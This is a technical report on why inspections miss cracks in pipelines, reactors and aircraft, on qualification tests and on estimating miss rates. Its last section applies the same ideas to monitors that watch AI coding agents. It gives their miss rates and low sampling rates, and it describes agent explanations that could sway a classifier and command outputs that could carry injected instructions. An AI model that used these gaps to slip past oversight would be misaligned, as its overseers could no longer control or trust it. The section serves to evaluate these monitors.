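| Enbridge's rule for digging | Deeper than 40% of the wall, or predicted to fail below the pipe's test pressure | Longest crack at least 2.5 inches, or depth of 25–40% of the wall |
| The 51.6-inch feature | 22% deep, predicted to fail above the test pressure | Longest crack 3.5 inches |
| Result | Leave in service | Dig |

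The supervisor's check therefore changed a correct result to a wrong one. PII later reanalyzed the feature with a newer method of estimating depth and put it at 32% of the wall thickness. Under the crack-field rule, that depth would have been another reason to dig.

Enbridge could also have recognised the danger by combining the crack tool's results with a 2004 survey, which had found corrosion up to 0.087 inches deep where the crack was later found to be deepest. The tool generally measured depth from the corroded surface, so the total depth was the crack depth plus the corrosion depth. If the 0.063-inch crack lay in the deepest corrosion, the total was 0.150 inches, or 53% of the wall thickness PII reported. That would have met the rule for digging even with the wrong label. But Enbridge had no process for adding the two depths when it assessed the tool's results, and PII had not explicitly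 told it that corrosion affected those results.

NTSB investigators said that digging might have prevented the rupture, the Associated Press (2012) reported.

### Where each inspection failed

The table adds three cases in which other steps in the inspection failed or a similar error occurred. At the North Anna nuclear plant, inspectors with hand-held ultrasonic probes missed five large cracks in a weld. Sanquist and colleagues report that the probes probably sent sound into the metal at the wrong angle, and that modelling showed they had a limited ability to detect such cracks. Near Cohasset, Minnesota, a pipeline burst in 2002 where an inspection tool had recorded an indication. The NTSB found that the indication did not meet the criteria for a crack, even when analysts interpreted it again after the accident. Another Enbridge pipeline burst at Neche, North Dakota, in January 2010. An ultrasonic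 tool had detected the defect the previous August, but analysts misclassified it and never reported it to Enbridge, according to the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA.

| Case | Failed link | What the inspection recorded | What revealed the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Anna | Signal absent | Little or no usable signal | A leak while workers machined the weld |
| Cohasset | Signal unflagged | An indication that did not meet the criteria for a crack | Rupture |
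| Shearon Harris | Signal unflagged | A crack signal that two analysts missed | EPRI's review a year later |
| United 1175 | Flag dismissed | A warm spot in 2010 and a larger one in 2015 | The blade broke in flight |
| United 328 | Flag dismissed | Two faint indications marked by software | The blade broke in flight |
| Palisades | Flag dismissed | A crack signal explained as the tube's shape | Boric acid from a leak |
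| Neche | Flag dismissed | A defect that analysts misclassified | Rupture |
| Marshall | Finding not acted on | Six reported features with the wrong label | Rupture |

Some cases fit more than one row. At Palisades, analysts also overlooked the signal from the leak, and at Marshall, the contractor's mistake led to the decision not to dig.

Each link needs a different remedy. Software that marks suspicious data might have helped at Shearon Harris, where the analysts seem not to have noticed the signal, but it did not help on United 328, where it marked the right place and the inspector dismissed the mark. Where inspectors dismissed a signal, the most useful step would have been to test the harmless explanation, for example with a new scan or a comparison with much older data. At Cohasset, a more careful analyst following the same criteria would still have passed the pipe, so the criteria needed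 to change. At North Anna, the inspectors needed a better probe.

### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Four of the eight cases involve a dismissed flag, but the proportion among all misses may be different, because investigators can study only the misses that someone discovers, usually when something breaks or leaks. Shearon Harris is the exception among these cases, and that miss was discovered only because the plant paid for a second review. Investigators rarely learn of cracks that grow slowly or that sit in parts a company scraps before they fail.

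Recorded data also make some misses much easier to recognise than others. Suppose ten cracked parts pass inspection and later fail. Five of the cracks left a recorded signal that someone dismissed, and the other five left none. Investigators can find the five dismissed signals in the files. The other five files show no signal, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the inspection missed a crack or the crack formed later. All the proven inspection errors could therefore be dismissed signals, even though these caused only half of the misses.

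The cases can't show how often inspectors are wrong to dismiss an indication, either. That would require knowing how often they were right, such as how many warm spots really were paint and how many odd echoes really came from the shape of a tube. Nobody investigates those decisions, because the parts stay in service without failing.

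## Qualifying a system before it is used

The analysts who misread the Palisades scans had all passed tests that included cracks of the kind they missed. A qualification shows what an inspection system can do under test conditions, so its value depends on how hard the test is and how well the result predicts performance in the plant. The US nuclear industry relies mainly on blind tests, while European plants combine trials with a written argument for why the inspection should work.

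### Why the US moved to blind tests

Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code for boilers and pressure vessels covers inspections at working nuclear plants. The first edition, in 1970, specified calibration methods, probe angles and recording rules in great detail, on the assumption that this would make inspections reliable.

Trials in the 1970s and leaks from cracks that inspectors had missed cast doubt on this. The NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, published in 2013, describes an attempt to fix the problem with a better procedure. In the early 1980s, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave inspection teams more effective probes and trained them to recognise the signals from flaws. The teams then did hardly any better in blind tests. The laboratory concluded that no written procedure could describe precisely how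 to tell a crack's echo from a harmless one.

ASME therefore added Appendix VIII to the code in 1989. The appendix lets an inspection company choose its own calibration method, as long as its procedure, equipment and people pass a practical test.

### How the American test works

The details here come from the 2007 edition of the code, with additions from 2008 and 2009. For stainless steel pipe welds, an inspection procedure must pass a test three times as large as the one for an individual inspector. If an inspector's test has ten flaws, the procedure's test has 30, and the inspectors using the procedure must find them all. In practice, some procedure tests have nearly 100 flaws.

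An individual inspector who finds eight of ten flaws can pass. If the procedure is meant to find stress corrosion cracks, which grow under stress in a corrosive environment, at least four of the flawed sections must contain such cracks and come from real plants. The inspector may miss only one of these cracks.

The organisers hide the specimens' markings and mix flawed and clean sections at random. They also vary the size of the test, so candidates don't know how many flaws to expect. Nobody may tell candidates afterwards how they did on particular specimens. This keeps the specimens usable for later tests, but it means candidates don't get the kind of feedback that seemed to help in the small trial by Virkkunen and colleagues.

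In tests on reactor vessels, the code requires at least 70% of the flaws to be cracks but allows some machined notches. Machined slots are usually easier to find than cracks, but the NRC reports that these small notches gave weaker signals than cracks of similar size and that candidates found fewer of them.

The scoring rules can also change how candidates behave. An early version of the test for measuring crack depth failed anyone who badly underestimated a single flaw, so candidates consistently overestimated. ASME replaced that rule with a limit of 0.125 inches on the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

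### What a pass supports

If an inspector finds each flaw with probability p, the chance of finding at least eight out of ten is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The table compares this with a stricter test.

| Inspector's true detection rate | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 | Chance of finding at least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% | 38% |
| 90% | 93% | 74% |
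| 95% | 99% | 91% |

The test also includes clean sections and limits the number of false calls. With 20 clean sections and a limit of three false calls, an inspector who reports flaws in 20% of clean sections would pass this part 41% of the time. If the same inspector finds only half the flaws, the chance of passing both parts is about 2% (0.05 × 0.41).

This is roughly what the designers wanted. According to the NRC, they aimed to pass fewer than 3% of inspectors with a detection rate under 50% and a false-call rate above 20%. They also wanted inspectors with a detection rate of at least 80% and a false-call rate below 20% to have a high chance of passing. But an inspector who finds exactly 80% of flaws would fail the detection part about one time in three.

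Finding eight out of ten flaws shows, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 49%. The procedure test is stronger, since finding 30 out of 30 supports a rate of at least 90.5%, and 100 out of 100 would support at least 97%. These figures apply to flaws like those in the test, and the procedure result doesn't show that each inspector who uses the procedure will do equally well.

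The designers knew that the individual test was too small to demonstrate 90% detection with 90% confidence. They chose it partly because specimens are expensive and they worried that a harder test would leave too few inspectors to do the work. An analysis of pipe leaks had also suggested that replacing poor inspection teams with good ones would prevent more leaks than making good teams excellent. The test therefore screens for weak inspectors, and it depends on candidates having the training and experience that another part of the code requires.

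This assumption affects what proportion of those who pass are weak. Suppose weak candidates find 50% of flaws and strong ones find 95%. If one candidate in ten is weak, about one in 160 of those who pass the detection part will be weak. If half the candidates are weak, one in 19 will be. The NRC warns that ASME would have to make the test harder if untrained people could take it.

Some evidence suggests that inspections improved. Candidates who took the test up to 2001 generally did better than inspectors in three trials held between 1981 and 1990, even counting the candidates who failed. The trials and the tests were separate exercises, so differences in specimens or conditions could explain part of the gain. By 2013, nobody was regularly analysing the qualification results, although the NRC considered them the only available information on inspectors' abilities across all the component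 types the appendix covers.

### The European technical justification

ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines practical trials with a technical justification, a document that collects evidence that an inspection can do its job. The evidence can include physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory measurements and experience in other plants.

The plant operator starts by specifying the component, the defects that inspectors must find and the performance required. The technical justification then identifies the essential parameters, which are the features of the equipment, component and defects that significantly affect the result. For each one, it gives a range within which the qualification is valid. For example, if a probe detects cracks well only when its beam is within three degrees of the intended angle, the procedure must include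 a check that the angle is within that range.

An independent qualification body reviews the evidence and decides what trials to hold. It can be an outside organisation, an independent part of the utility or a panel set up for one job. ENIQ prefers to test the procedure and equipment in an open trial, where the inspection team can know about the flaws but has to explain its results in detail. This can reveal a team that got the right answer for a bad reason. Individual inspectors can then take a blind trial. Testing the procedure and the people separately makes it easier to tell which caused a failure.

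The trials normally include worst-case defects, so that the justification can use physical reasoning to extend the results of a small trial to easier defects that were not tested.

The qualification certificate must state any limitations, for example that the inspection can detect cracks but cannot measure them accurately enough. It doesn't count as approval from the regulator.

### Which approach is more convincing?

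The advantage of a blind test is that a sound theory of how the inspection works can't make up for missed flaws. The test can also expose problems that nobody thought to include in a justification. Its main weakness is that it covers only the kinds of flaw in the specimens. In 2013, the NRC noted that Appendix VIII had no rules for adding newly discovered kinds of cracking to the tests. The tests also didn't check whether inspectors could tell cracks that had grown in service from harmless manufacturing flaws. The NRC believed that confusing the two had led plants to make expensive, unnecessary repairs.

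A technical justification can cover more kinds of defect, and it explains why the inspection should work. But the people who write it often want the inspection approved, and reviewers with the same background may share their mistaken assumptions. After inspectors at the North Anna plant missed five cracks, the problems the NRC listed included the quality of the technical justification, the probe design, and the plant's use of a mockup.

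Where specimens are affordable, qualification should depend mainly on the blind test, because a missed crack is harder to explain away. The justification is most useful for choosing which cracks to include in the test and for identifying conditions it did not cover.

### Putting a number on a written argument

Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, propose a way to combine the justification and the trials in one figure. Experts decide how many practical trials the justification is worth, and the calculation adds these to the real ones. It starts by treating every detection rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the experts find no weaknesses in the justification and the inspectors find every flaw, the detection rate supported at 95% confidence is

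0.05^(1 / (n + m + 1))

where n is the number of real flaws and m is the number of trials that the justification is worth. With ten real flaws, the results are as follows.

| Value of the justification, in successful trials | Detection rate supported |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 50 | 95% |

The evidence from the specimens is the same in every row, so the rows differ only because of the experts' judgement. The method makes that judgement visible, so a reviewer who disagrees with it can see how much it affects the result. But the method doesn't give the experts a way to check whether 20 was the right number.

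The justification can also lower the estimate. In one of Gandossi and Simola's examples, the justification is worth 20 trials, but part of the evidence suggests that inspectors might occasionally miss a difficult defect. The experts therefore count it as 19.5 successes and half a miss. The inspectors may then need to find more real flaws to reach a given target than if they had no justification. Gandossi and Simola suggest avoiding this by counting only successes, but that would hide a known weakness. If the evidence shows that an inspection sometimes misses defects, it makes sense to require more trials.

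### Approving aircraft inspections

Civil aviation largely separates the approval of an inspection method from the approval of the people who use it. US rules require maintenance staff to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or others acceptable to the FAA, so a manufacturer can introduce a new inspection by adding it to the manual. Inspectors qualify under EN 4179 in Europe or its American counterpart, NAS 410.

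A method can therefore enter service before a proper qualification exists for its inspectors, as happened with Pratt & Whitney's thermal imaging of fan blades.

The U.S. Air Force bases its inspection intervals on a90/95, the crack size that an inspection has at least a 90% chance of detecting, with 95% confidence. A few dozen test cracks can be enough to establish this size, because the standard requires a 90% chance of detection in a single inspection, not near certainty.

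### ENIQ's rules for learned systems

For software that learns from examples, ENIQ still combines a justification with trials but expects experiments to provide more of the evidence. The developer explains the choice of algorithm, how it might fail and what data it was trained on, but doesn't have to justify every number inside a neural network.

The developer needs three separate sets of data: a training set that the software learns from, a test set for monitoring its progress, and a qualification set for measuring its final performance. If a developer tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best on the test set, that score will probably be too high, because some versions do well by luck. The qualification set gives a fairer estimate if nobody has used it to choose between versions.

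ENIQ also suggests training several models on different parts of the data. If their results differ greatly, performance depends heavily on which examples were used for training, and a good score from one model deserves less confidence.

ENIQ recommends one blind trial for learned systems instead of the usual open and blind trials. The operator has less to do, so there is less reason to test the procedure and the operator separately. An open trial could also give the developer information that would help the software pass the blind one.

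The trial can include defects smaller than the target size to show the qualification body how much margin the system has. The software can still pass if it misses these. Suppose it has to find all cracks at least 3 mm deep. If it also finds most of the 2 mm cracks, a slightly weaker signal in the plant is less likely to cause a miss. If it finds every 3 mm crack but almost none at 2.8 mm, a small change in conditions could make it miss cracks it has to find.

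These rules apply even when the software only advises an analyst. A qualification body can sometimes accept earlier evidence without a new trial if the system has worked in a similar setting and the developer can show that the incoming data have not changed. It should require strong evidence of this, because in the tests by Sun and colleagues, a change of beam angle alone made a network fail.

In the US, Appendix VIII had a clause about algorithms that make automated decisions by 2013, but the NRC knew of no one who had used it. At the start of 2026, the NRC still had researchers evaluating automated analysis software for nuclear welds.

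### Frozen software and requalification

ENIQ requires developers to freeze the software before qualification so that it stops learning. Software that kept learning in the plant could come to differ from the version that passed the trial. In aviation, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use. EASA, the European regulator, limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models frozen at the time of approval.

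A plant can still collect data to improve the model. ENIQ describes an arrangement in which the frozen model is used for inspections while a second model learns from the new data. Nobody may use the second model's results in an inspection until that model has been qualified as a new version.

Under the ENIQ methodology, a certificate for equipment or a procedure can remain valid indefinitely as long as nothing relevant changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the procedure needs no new review, but the qualification body must assess any technical change. Certificates for people normally expire after an agreed period.

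Appendix VIII also treats a software change as a reason to requalify. The NRC reports that companies have done this by testing the new version on a smaller set of flaws or by analysing what changed. Analysing the change works well if a programmer has altered a few lines that control the screen layout. It is much less convincing for a retrained neural network, because retraining may have changed millions of numbers and nobody can tell from reading them which cracks the network will now miss. Engineers should therefore run a retrained network on the old test data again to spot any flaws it no longer finds, and then put it through a new blind trial.

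Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a pass requires finding all 30 flaws in a test, a system that finds 90% of flaws has a 4% chance of passing. If a developer submits ten versions like this and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 35%. The new trial also needs fresh flaws, because a developer who learns the results can adjust the software to the old ones. The qualification body should record failed attempts and take them into account when it judges a pass.

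### Can a few dozen defects support a claim of very rare misses?

A small number of trials cannot show on their own that a system rarely misses flaws. A system that finds 30 flaws out of 30 could still miss almost one in ten. Supporting a miss rate of one in 1,000 through trials alone would take about 3,000 flaws without a miss. In the scheme that Gandossi and Simola propose, a justification combined with trials on 30 real flaws would have to count as more than 2,900 successful trials to support the same rate.

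Defenders of small trials reply that physical reasoning and worst-case defects provide the rest of the evidence that a system is reliable. For a simple alarm with a fixed threshold, they have a good case. Suppose the alarm goes off when the signal reaches 200 units, and the hardest crack that inspectors need to find gives an average signal of 300. If the signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, the alarm will miss that crack about once in 30,000 inspections. Engineers could measure the average and the spread with a few dozen cracks, but they would also need good reason to think that very weak signals are as rare as the bell curve implies.

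The argument is weaker when a person makes the decision, because physical reasoning can show that a signal will be there but not that someone will interpret it correctly. The crack at Palisades gave a detectable signal in repeated examinations, and the analysts explained it away.

It is also weaker for a learned system, because the defect that is hardest for the system to find may not be one we would expect to be difficult from the physics. The network that Sun and colleagues tested missed a large crack in most images of it but always detected a much smaller one in another specimen. ENIQ partly addresses this by treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as possible worst cases, but this works only for types that someone has thought of and can label.

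A small trial can easily leave out an important type of defect. Suppose a network finds every defect except one type that makes up 5% of those in service. If engineers choose 30 defects at random, there is a 21% chance that none will be of that type, in which case the network will get a perfect score. Engineers can avoid this by deliberately including every known type, but then the number of defects needed grows quickly. Gandossi and Simola quote ENIQ's calculation that a system must find all 59 of 59 defects of each type to support a claim of 95% detection at 95% confidence. If there were five types of defect and four probe settings, and the developer couldn't assume that success with one combination means the system will succeed with another, the trial would need 1,180 tests (5 × 4 × 59).

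Software can at least run through recorded data cheaply, but the number of different cracks still limits what such a test can support.

Physical reasoning can still help show that the probe will record a usable signal from each kind of crack, because a learned system depends on the probe just as a human analyst does. Experiments are mostly needed to find out whether the software will recognise that signal. If a developer claims that the software misses only one crack in 1,000, the qualification body should ask for tests on far more than a few dozen cracks, or approve the software only for uses where a higher miss rate is acceptable.

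## Checking for misses and adjusting reliance in service

A qualification trial with a few dozen defects can easily fail to reveal rare misses, so a plant has to keep checking for them after it starts using the software. This is harder than running a trial because nobody knows where the real defects are. The results of these checks should determine how much of the data people keep reading themselves.

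### The first qualified AI inspection, at Ringhals

In 2025, the Swedish utility Vattenfall used AI to screen ultrasonic scans of reactor heads at two units of its Ringhals plant. According to EPRI Journal, this was the first AI application in a nuclear plant to require regulatory approval. ASNT's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing at Swedish Nuclear* reports that the inspection company Wesdyne used a system developed by Trueflaw and EPRI.

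Vattenfall wanted shorter outages, so it had the software screen all the data before any analyst saw it. Leif Esp, the EPRI manager who worked with the utility, called this "kind of an aggressive first step". In EPRI's American field trials, analysts had tried the tool separately from the formal inspections. Ringhals had no mockups of its own, so EPRI shipped some from the US, and the Swedish qualification body approved them after a technical review.

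The qualification had an open stage and a blind stage. In the blind stage, the software had to flag every known flaw before the analysts could look at any data. They then received the flagged regions and access to the rest of the recording. Everyone who took the test with the software passed. EPRI Journal doesn't give the number of flaws, which matters because even a perfect score on 30 flaws supports a detection rate of only about 90%.

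At the first outage, the analysts didn't trust the software and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything. At the second outage, the plant relied on the software from the start, and the examination took less time.

### What a few days of agreement can show

Rereading those scans gave the analysts a chance to find any cracks the software had missed. But agreement between the software and the analysts is evidence about the miss rate only if the scans contained cracks.

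Suppose one reactor head in 50 has a crack, and the software misses half of all cracks. Even analysts who catch every crack would agree with it on 99 heads out of 100. A team could use the software for years before seeing it miss a crack.

EPRI Journal gives no count of real flaws in the Ringhals scans, and there may have been none. The software is now qualified for two units, according to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026). One of them, Ringhals 4, received a new reactor head in 2004, according to *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2004* (2005), a report by SKI and SSI, Sweden's two nuclear regulators at the time. Many older heads had tubes made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy prone to stress corrosion cracking, but American plants fitted replacement heads with tubes of a more resistant metal, Alloy 690. *Technical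 Basis for Reexamination Interval for Alloy 690 PWR Reactor Vessel Top* (White, Fuhr and colleagues, 2014) reports no known corrosion cracks that started in Alloy 690 tubes in service. If the new head at Ringhals has the same alloy, its scans probably contained very few cracks or none.

If the scans did contain flaws and the software flagged them all, the zero-miss bound applies. The lower bound on the detection rate would be only 37% with three flaws and 74% with ten. These figures assume the analysts would have noticed any flaw the software missed.

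Harmless marks could provide some further evidence. In EPRI's 2022 field trial, more than half of the flags came from weld interfaces or mechanical marks that an inspector needed to judge. The Ringhals analysts could have listed every mark they wanted to examine more closely before seeing the flags, then checked how many of those marks the software had also flagged. A high share would show that the software was responding to real features in that plant's data, although a scratch may be easier to detect than a tight crack.

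The analysts also knew that the software had passed a blind test, so their confidence had some basis. The days of rereading probably added little beyond reassurance that the software wasn't failing in some obvious way.

### Finding misses after approval

The most direct way to check for misses is to add defects at known locations. A supervisor can paste virtual flaws into copies of the day's scan files and count how many the software flags. The original files must stay unaltered, or the plant could start planning repairs for a crack that doesn't exist. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

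A virtual flaw tests only the steps after the recording. To test the probe as well, the crew has to scan a physical mockup with the same equipment. Testing with 300 copies of three cracks also gives much weaker evidence than testing with 300 different cracks. Virkkunen (2025), Trueflaw's chief executive, acknowledges in the presentation *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia* that reactor-head developers started with few flaws to copy.

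Seeded defects can also test the reviewer if the supervisor leaves them in the flagged data. Reviewers may catch a larger share of defects when some are seeded, because they see defects more often. This helps as long as the seeding continues, but the measured miss rate would no longer apply if it stopped.

Rereading a random sample of unflagged data can reveal real misses, but it is inefficient when misses are rare. In the example with 100,000 parts, the machine passes about 97,000, of which one is defective on average. Rereading the data for 5% of the passed parts takes about 40 hours and has only a 5% chance of including the missed defect.

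If the software records a score for each part, inspectors can choose a better sample. With the signal and noise curves from that example, about 80% of the missed defects score between 1.20 and the threshold of 1.88, as do around 8,500 good parts. Rereading a random half of these parts takes about 35 hours and has a 40% chance of including the missed defect. The inspectors should also reread a small random sample of the lower-scoring parts, because a learned system may give a very low score to a type of crack it has never seen. If they reread 1% of those parts, each miss they find represents about 100 misses among them.

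A workshop can also cut up retired parts that passed their last inspection, which can reveal cracks even if they left no readable signal in the recording. This is expensive, and it measures misses only if the workshop chooses some of the parts at random. When Pratt & Whitney cut up 15 flagged fan blades and found cracks in nine, it learned how often the flags were right, but nothing about cracks in the blades that had passed.

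The slowest way to learn of a miss is from a later failure. SKI and SSI report that scheduled inspections and tests had found 92% of the recorded damage to mechanical equipment in Swedish reactors. The other 8% was found through leaks or in other ways. The 8% is not a miss rate, because the total leaves out damage that nobody has found, and some of the 8% may have been in places that the inspections weren't meant to cover.

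Engineers can sometimes use a pressure test to make a defective part fail before it would in service. NRC's *Overview of Reactor Pressure Boundary Integrity Issues* reports that the first sign of cracking in the Alloy 600 tubes of a reactor head was a leak during such a test at the French plant Bugey 3 in 1991. Nuclear Engineering International's *Project head inspection* reports that inspectors found cracks in the head of Ringhals 2 the following May. A pressure test doesn't depend on anyone interpreting an echo, so it can reveal a crack that both the software and the analysts would miss. But it reveals only cracks that leak or break under the test pressure.

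Stored recordings let developers learn more from each failure. A developer could run new software on a series of old scans, like those from Palisades, to see how early it would have flagged the crack.

### Why checking only the flags hides misses

Pipeline operators usually dig only where an inspection tool has reported something, so their excavations mostly check what the tool reported rather than what it may have missed. Under API 1163, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for these tools, operators compare a tool's results with its stated performance, often using measurements from those excavations.

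Suppose a pipeline has 100 cracks that a tool should report. The tool finds 80 of them and also reports 20 harmless features as cracks. The operator digs at 25 of the 100 reported places and finds 20 cracks. The digs give a good estimate of how often a report is correct (80%) and let the operator check how accurately the tool measured the cracks.

The excavations provide no information about the 20 missed cracks. The tool had reported every crack they uncovered, so the operator would calculate a detection rate of 100% from these 25 places alone, even if the tool had missed 800 cracks. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It affects evaluations of diagnostic tests when doctors do further examinations only on patients who test positive.

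Digging at random would remove the bias but would be extremely expensive. A 100 km pipeline made of 12 m lengths has about 8,300 lengths. If the 20 missed cracks are all in different lengths, only about one length in 400 contains one. A cheaper option is to examine all the pipe exposed by each excavation, not just the reported feature. Any unreported crack found there is a known miss. This sample is not random, since cracks often occur near other cracks, but it can at least show that the tool misses some. The operator can also run a second tool that uses a different physical method and dig where only that tool reports a crack.

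A nuclear plant whose inspectors read only the flagged regions has the same problem. Its records will show how many flags were cracks and how many were scratches, but they will contain almost no misses, even if the software misses many cracks.

### Estimating what both readers missed

When a person and a machine examine the same data separately, the overlap between their results helps estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose the person finds 18 defects and the machine finds 20, with 15 found by both.

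| | Machine found it | Machine missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person found it | 15 | 3 |
| Person missed it | 5 | Unknown |

The machine found 15 of the person's 18 defects, or 83%. If it found the same share of all the defects, its 20 finds are 83% of the total:

total = 18 × 20 / 15 = 24

Together, the machine and the person found 23 different defects (18 + 20 − 15) of an estimated 24, which leaves about one undetected. The estimated miss rate is 4 in 24 for the machine and 6 in 24 for the person. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

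The calculation assumes that a defect missed by one reader is no harder than average for the other, but some defects are hard for both. Suppose the part also contains six cracks at an angle that returns no echo. Neither reader finds any of them, so the counts in the table and the estimate of 24 don't change. The true total is now 30, seven defects remain undetected, and the machine's miss rate is 33% instead of 17%.

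The simulated X-ray study by Xia and colleagues suggests how large this error can be. Of 100 cracks 53 microns deep, each of two inspectors would find about 90, and both would find the same 87. Together they would find 93, and the formula also gives a total of 90 × 90 / 87 = 93, which implies that no cracks remain when seven do. A person and a machine may be less alike in which cracks they miss, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between their detection thresholds, the formula would estimate that about 0.6 cracks remained when the real number was 3.2.

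The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. The two readings also have to be separate, because a person who has seen the machine's flags will tend to find the same defects. Someone also has to remove the false calls before counting. If a plant has no real cracks, as may have been true at Ringhals, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

### When the flag rate changes

ENIQ treats a rise in false calls as an early warning because misses are hard to count and flags are easy to count. Clean regions also far outnumber defects, so errors on unfamiliar data should appear first as false calls.

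Suppose a scan has 10,000 clean regions and the software normally flags 3% of them, or 300. If the regions are independent, chance alone would change this number by about 17 from scan to scan. A rise to 400 would be obvious after one scan, but noticing a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 80% would take dozens of real cracks, which a plant might not see in decades.

In EPRI's tests on old reactor-head recordings, an unfamiliar equipment setup raised the flag rate, which gives this argument some support. But the software still flagged every flawed region, so a higher flag rate is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the software is missing more flaws.

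A flag rate that rises gives no help with software that becomes quieter. Suppose a worn probe weakens everything it records by 30%, both signal and noise. With the same curves and threshold as before, the results for 100,000 parts would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parts flagged | 3,018 | about 380 |
| Defects detected | 95% | 80% |

The miss rate has quadrupled, but the reviewers have only an eighth as much work. A manager watching only for extra false calls could easily mistake this for an improvement. The plant should therefore investigate unexpected falls in the flag rate as well as rises.

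Some failures don't change the false-call rate. For example, the network that Elen and colleagues tested missed every flaw image from one specimen without making a false call. Only known defects would have revealed this, so counting flags can't replace seeding. Scanning a reference block with known reflectors before each inspection would also help catch a weak probe.

### Reducing human rereading in stages

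To save time, a plant can cut back on full readings in stages instead of going straight to reading only the flags. The table gives one possible sequence for a reactor head with 65 tubes. It uses 90 minutes for a full reading of each tube and leaves out the time to review the flags.

| Stage | What people read | Rereading per head | Evidence needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the data, before they see the flags | 98 hours | Qualification of the software |
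| 2 | The flags and a random 25% of the rest | 24 hours | 59 different seeded defects without a miss, which supports 95% detection |
| 3 | The flags and a random 5% of the rest | 5 hours | 299 different seeded defects without a miss, which supports 99% detection |

Before each step, the analysts should also have explained every serious disagreement with the software, and the flag rate should have been stable. The exact numbers depend on the harm a missed crack could cause. A plant might need stronger evidence for a tube that could break off than for one that would leak slowly and visibly.

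The conditions for going back matter just as much, and the plant should write them down before it has a reason to avoid them:

- If the software misses a seeded defect that it was qualified to find, people return to the previous stage while engineers look for the cause.
- If the flag rate moves outside its normal range in either direction, people read all of that scan.
- If anyone finds a real crack that the software missed, people return to stage 1 and reread earlier recordings that could contain similar cracks.
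- If the software, probe or procedure changes, people return to stage 1 until the new combination has its own evidence.

Software upgrades could make the last condition expensive. EPRI Journal reports that EPRI is working on a process to requalify its tool each time the algorithm changes. A developer can quickly run a new version on stored scan files, but the plant would need fresh seeded defects for those files.

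The random sample should continue even at stage 3. A 5% sample would probably miss any single overlooked crack, but it could reveal a problem that affects many scans, such as software that fails to process part of each file. Sampling also keeps analysts in practice at reading a whole recording.

A plant can start collecting evidence before the software has any official role. EPRI (2025) says that American plants can use its tool as a backup after some training, without qualification. ENIQ wants qualification even for this use. If the analysts record their own findings before seeing the software's, the plant can also build up an independent comparison of the two.

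The main obstacle is the number of seeded defects needed. Supporting a detection rate of 99% takes 299 seeded defects without a miss, or 299 days at one a day. A reactor-head review lasts about four days, so at that rate it would take 75 outages. Seeding one defect in each tube would reduce this to reviews of about five heads. Plants that use the same frozen software on similar equipment could also share their results.

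Even software that finds 99.5% of defects has only a 22% chance of passing this test, because it must find all 299. A plant can allow one miss, but it then needs 473 defects to support the same 99% detection rate. It has to choose between these rules before testing, because adding defects only after a miss makes weak software more likely to pass.

At some companies, inspectors already review only what the software flags. At the testing company DEKRA, they have done this since 2019 in ultrasonic inspections of hollow railway axles, according to Virkkunen. Those years of use are good evidence that the software saves time. They would also be evidence of a low miss rate if DEKRA had regularly seeded defects or reread unflagged axles, or if later inspections by another method had found no missed cracks.

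## Measuring the misses of monitors that watch AI systems

AI developers have much the same problem as a company whose inspectors review only what the software flags. Their AI monitors check far more activity than people could, and people rarely look at what the monitors don't flag. Developers and outside evaluators have recently begun to publish miss rates for these monitors, based on tests much like those used in industrial inspection.

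### What a monitor reads

Many monitors watch coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands. An agent leaves a record of the user's instructions, its written reasoning (chain of thought), the commands it ran and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, compares monitors that read the reasoning, the actions or the whole record. A monitor that reads only actions can flag an unauthorised deletion. It is less useful for catching deliberately poor work, because an honest mistake can look the same.

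Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its monitor different information. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether each risky action by Anthropic's coding agent may run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of commands, which might contain hostile instructions.

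The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second stage reasons about each action the first flagged before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the correct flags.

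A monitor also misses harmful actions in traffic it doesn't read. The personal blog rud.is (2026) lists the sampling rates that Anthropic published in August 2026 for monitors that check its internal traffic afterwards. The rates ranged from 100% for reasoning in common agent setups to 0.02% for the least closely watched traffic. If a monitor detects 99% of the harmful actions it reads but reads only 5% of the traffic, it detects about 5% of all harmful actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of that month, reports that the company had extended these checks to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

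### Tests with known answers

Blind tests are easy to adapt to AI monitors. Testers collect harmful and harmless examples, hide the answers from the monitor and count its errors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models this way on 3,010 examples from question answering, coding and reasoning, pairing misbehaviour with harmless counterparts. It found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms.

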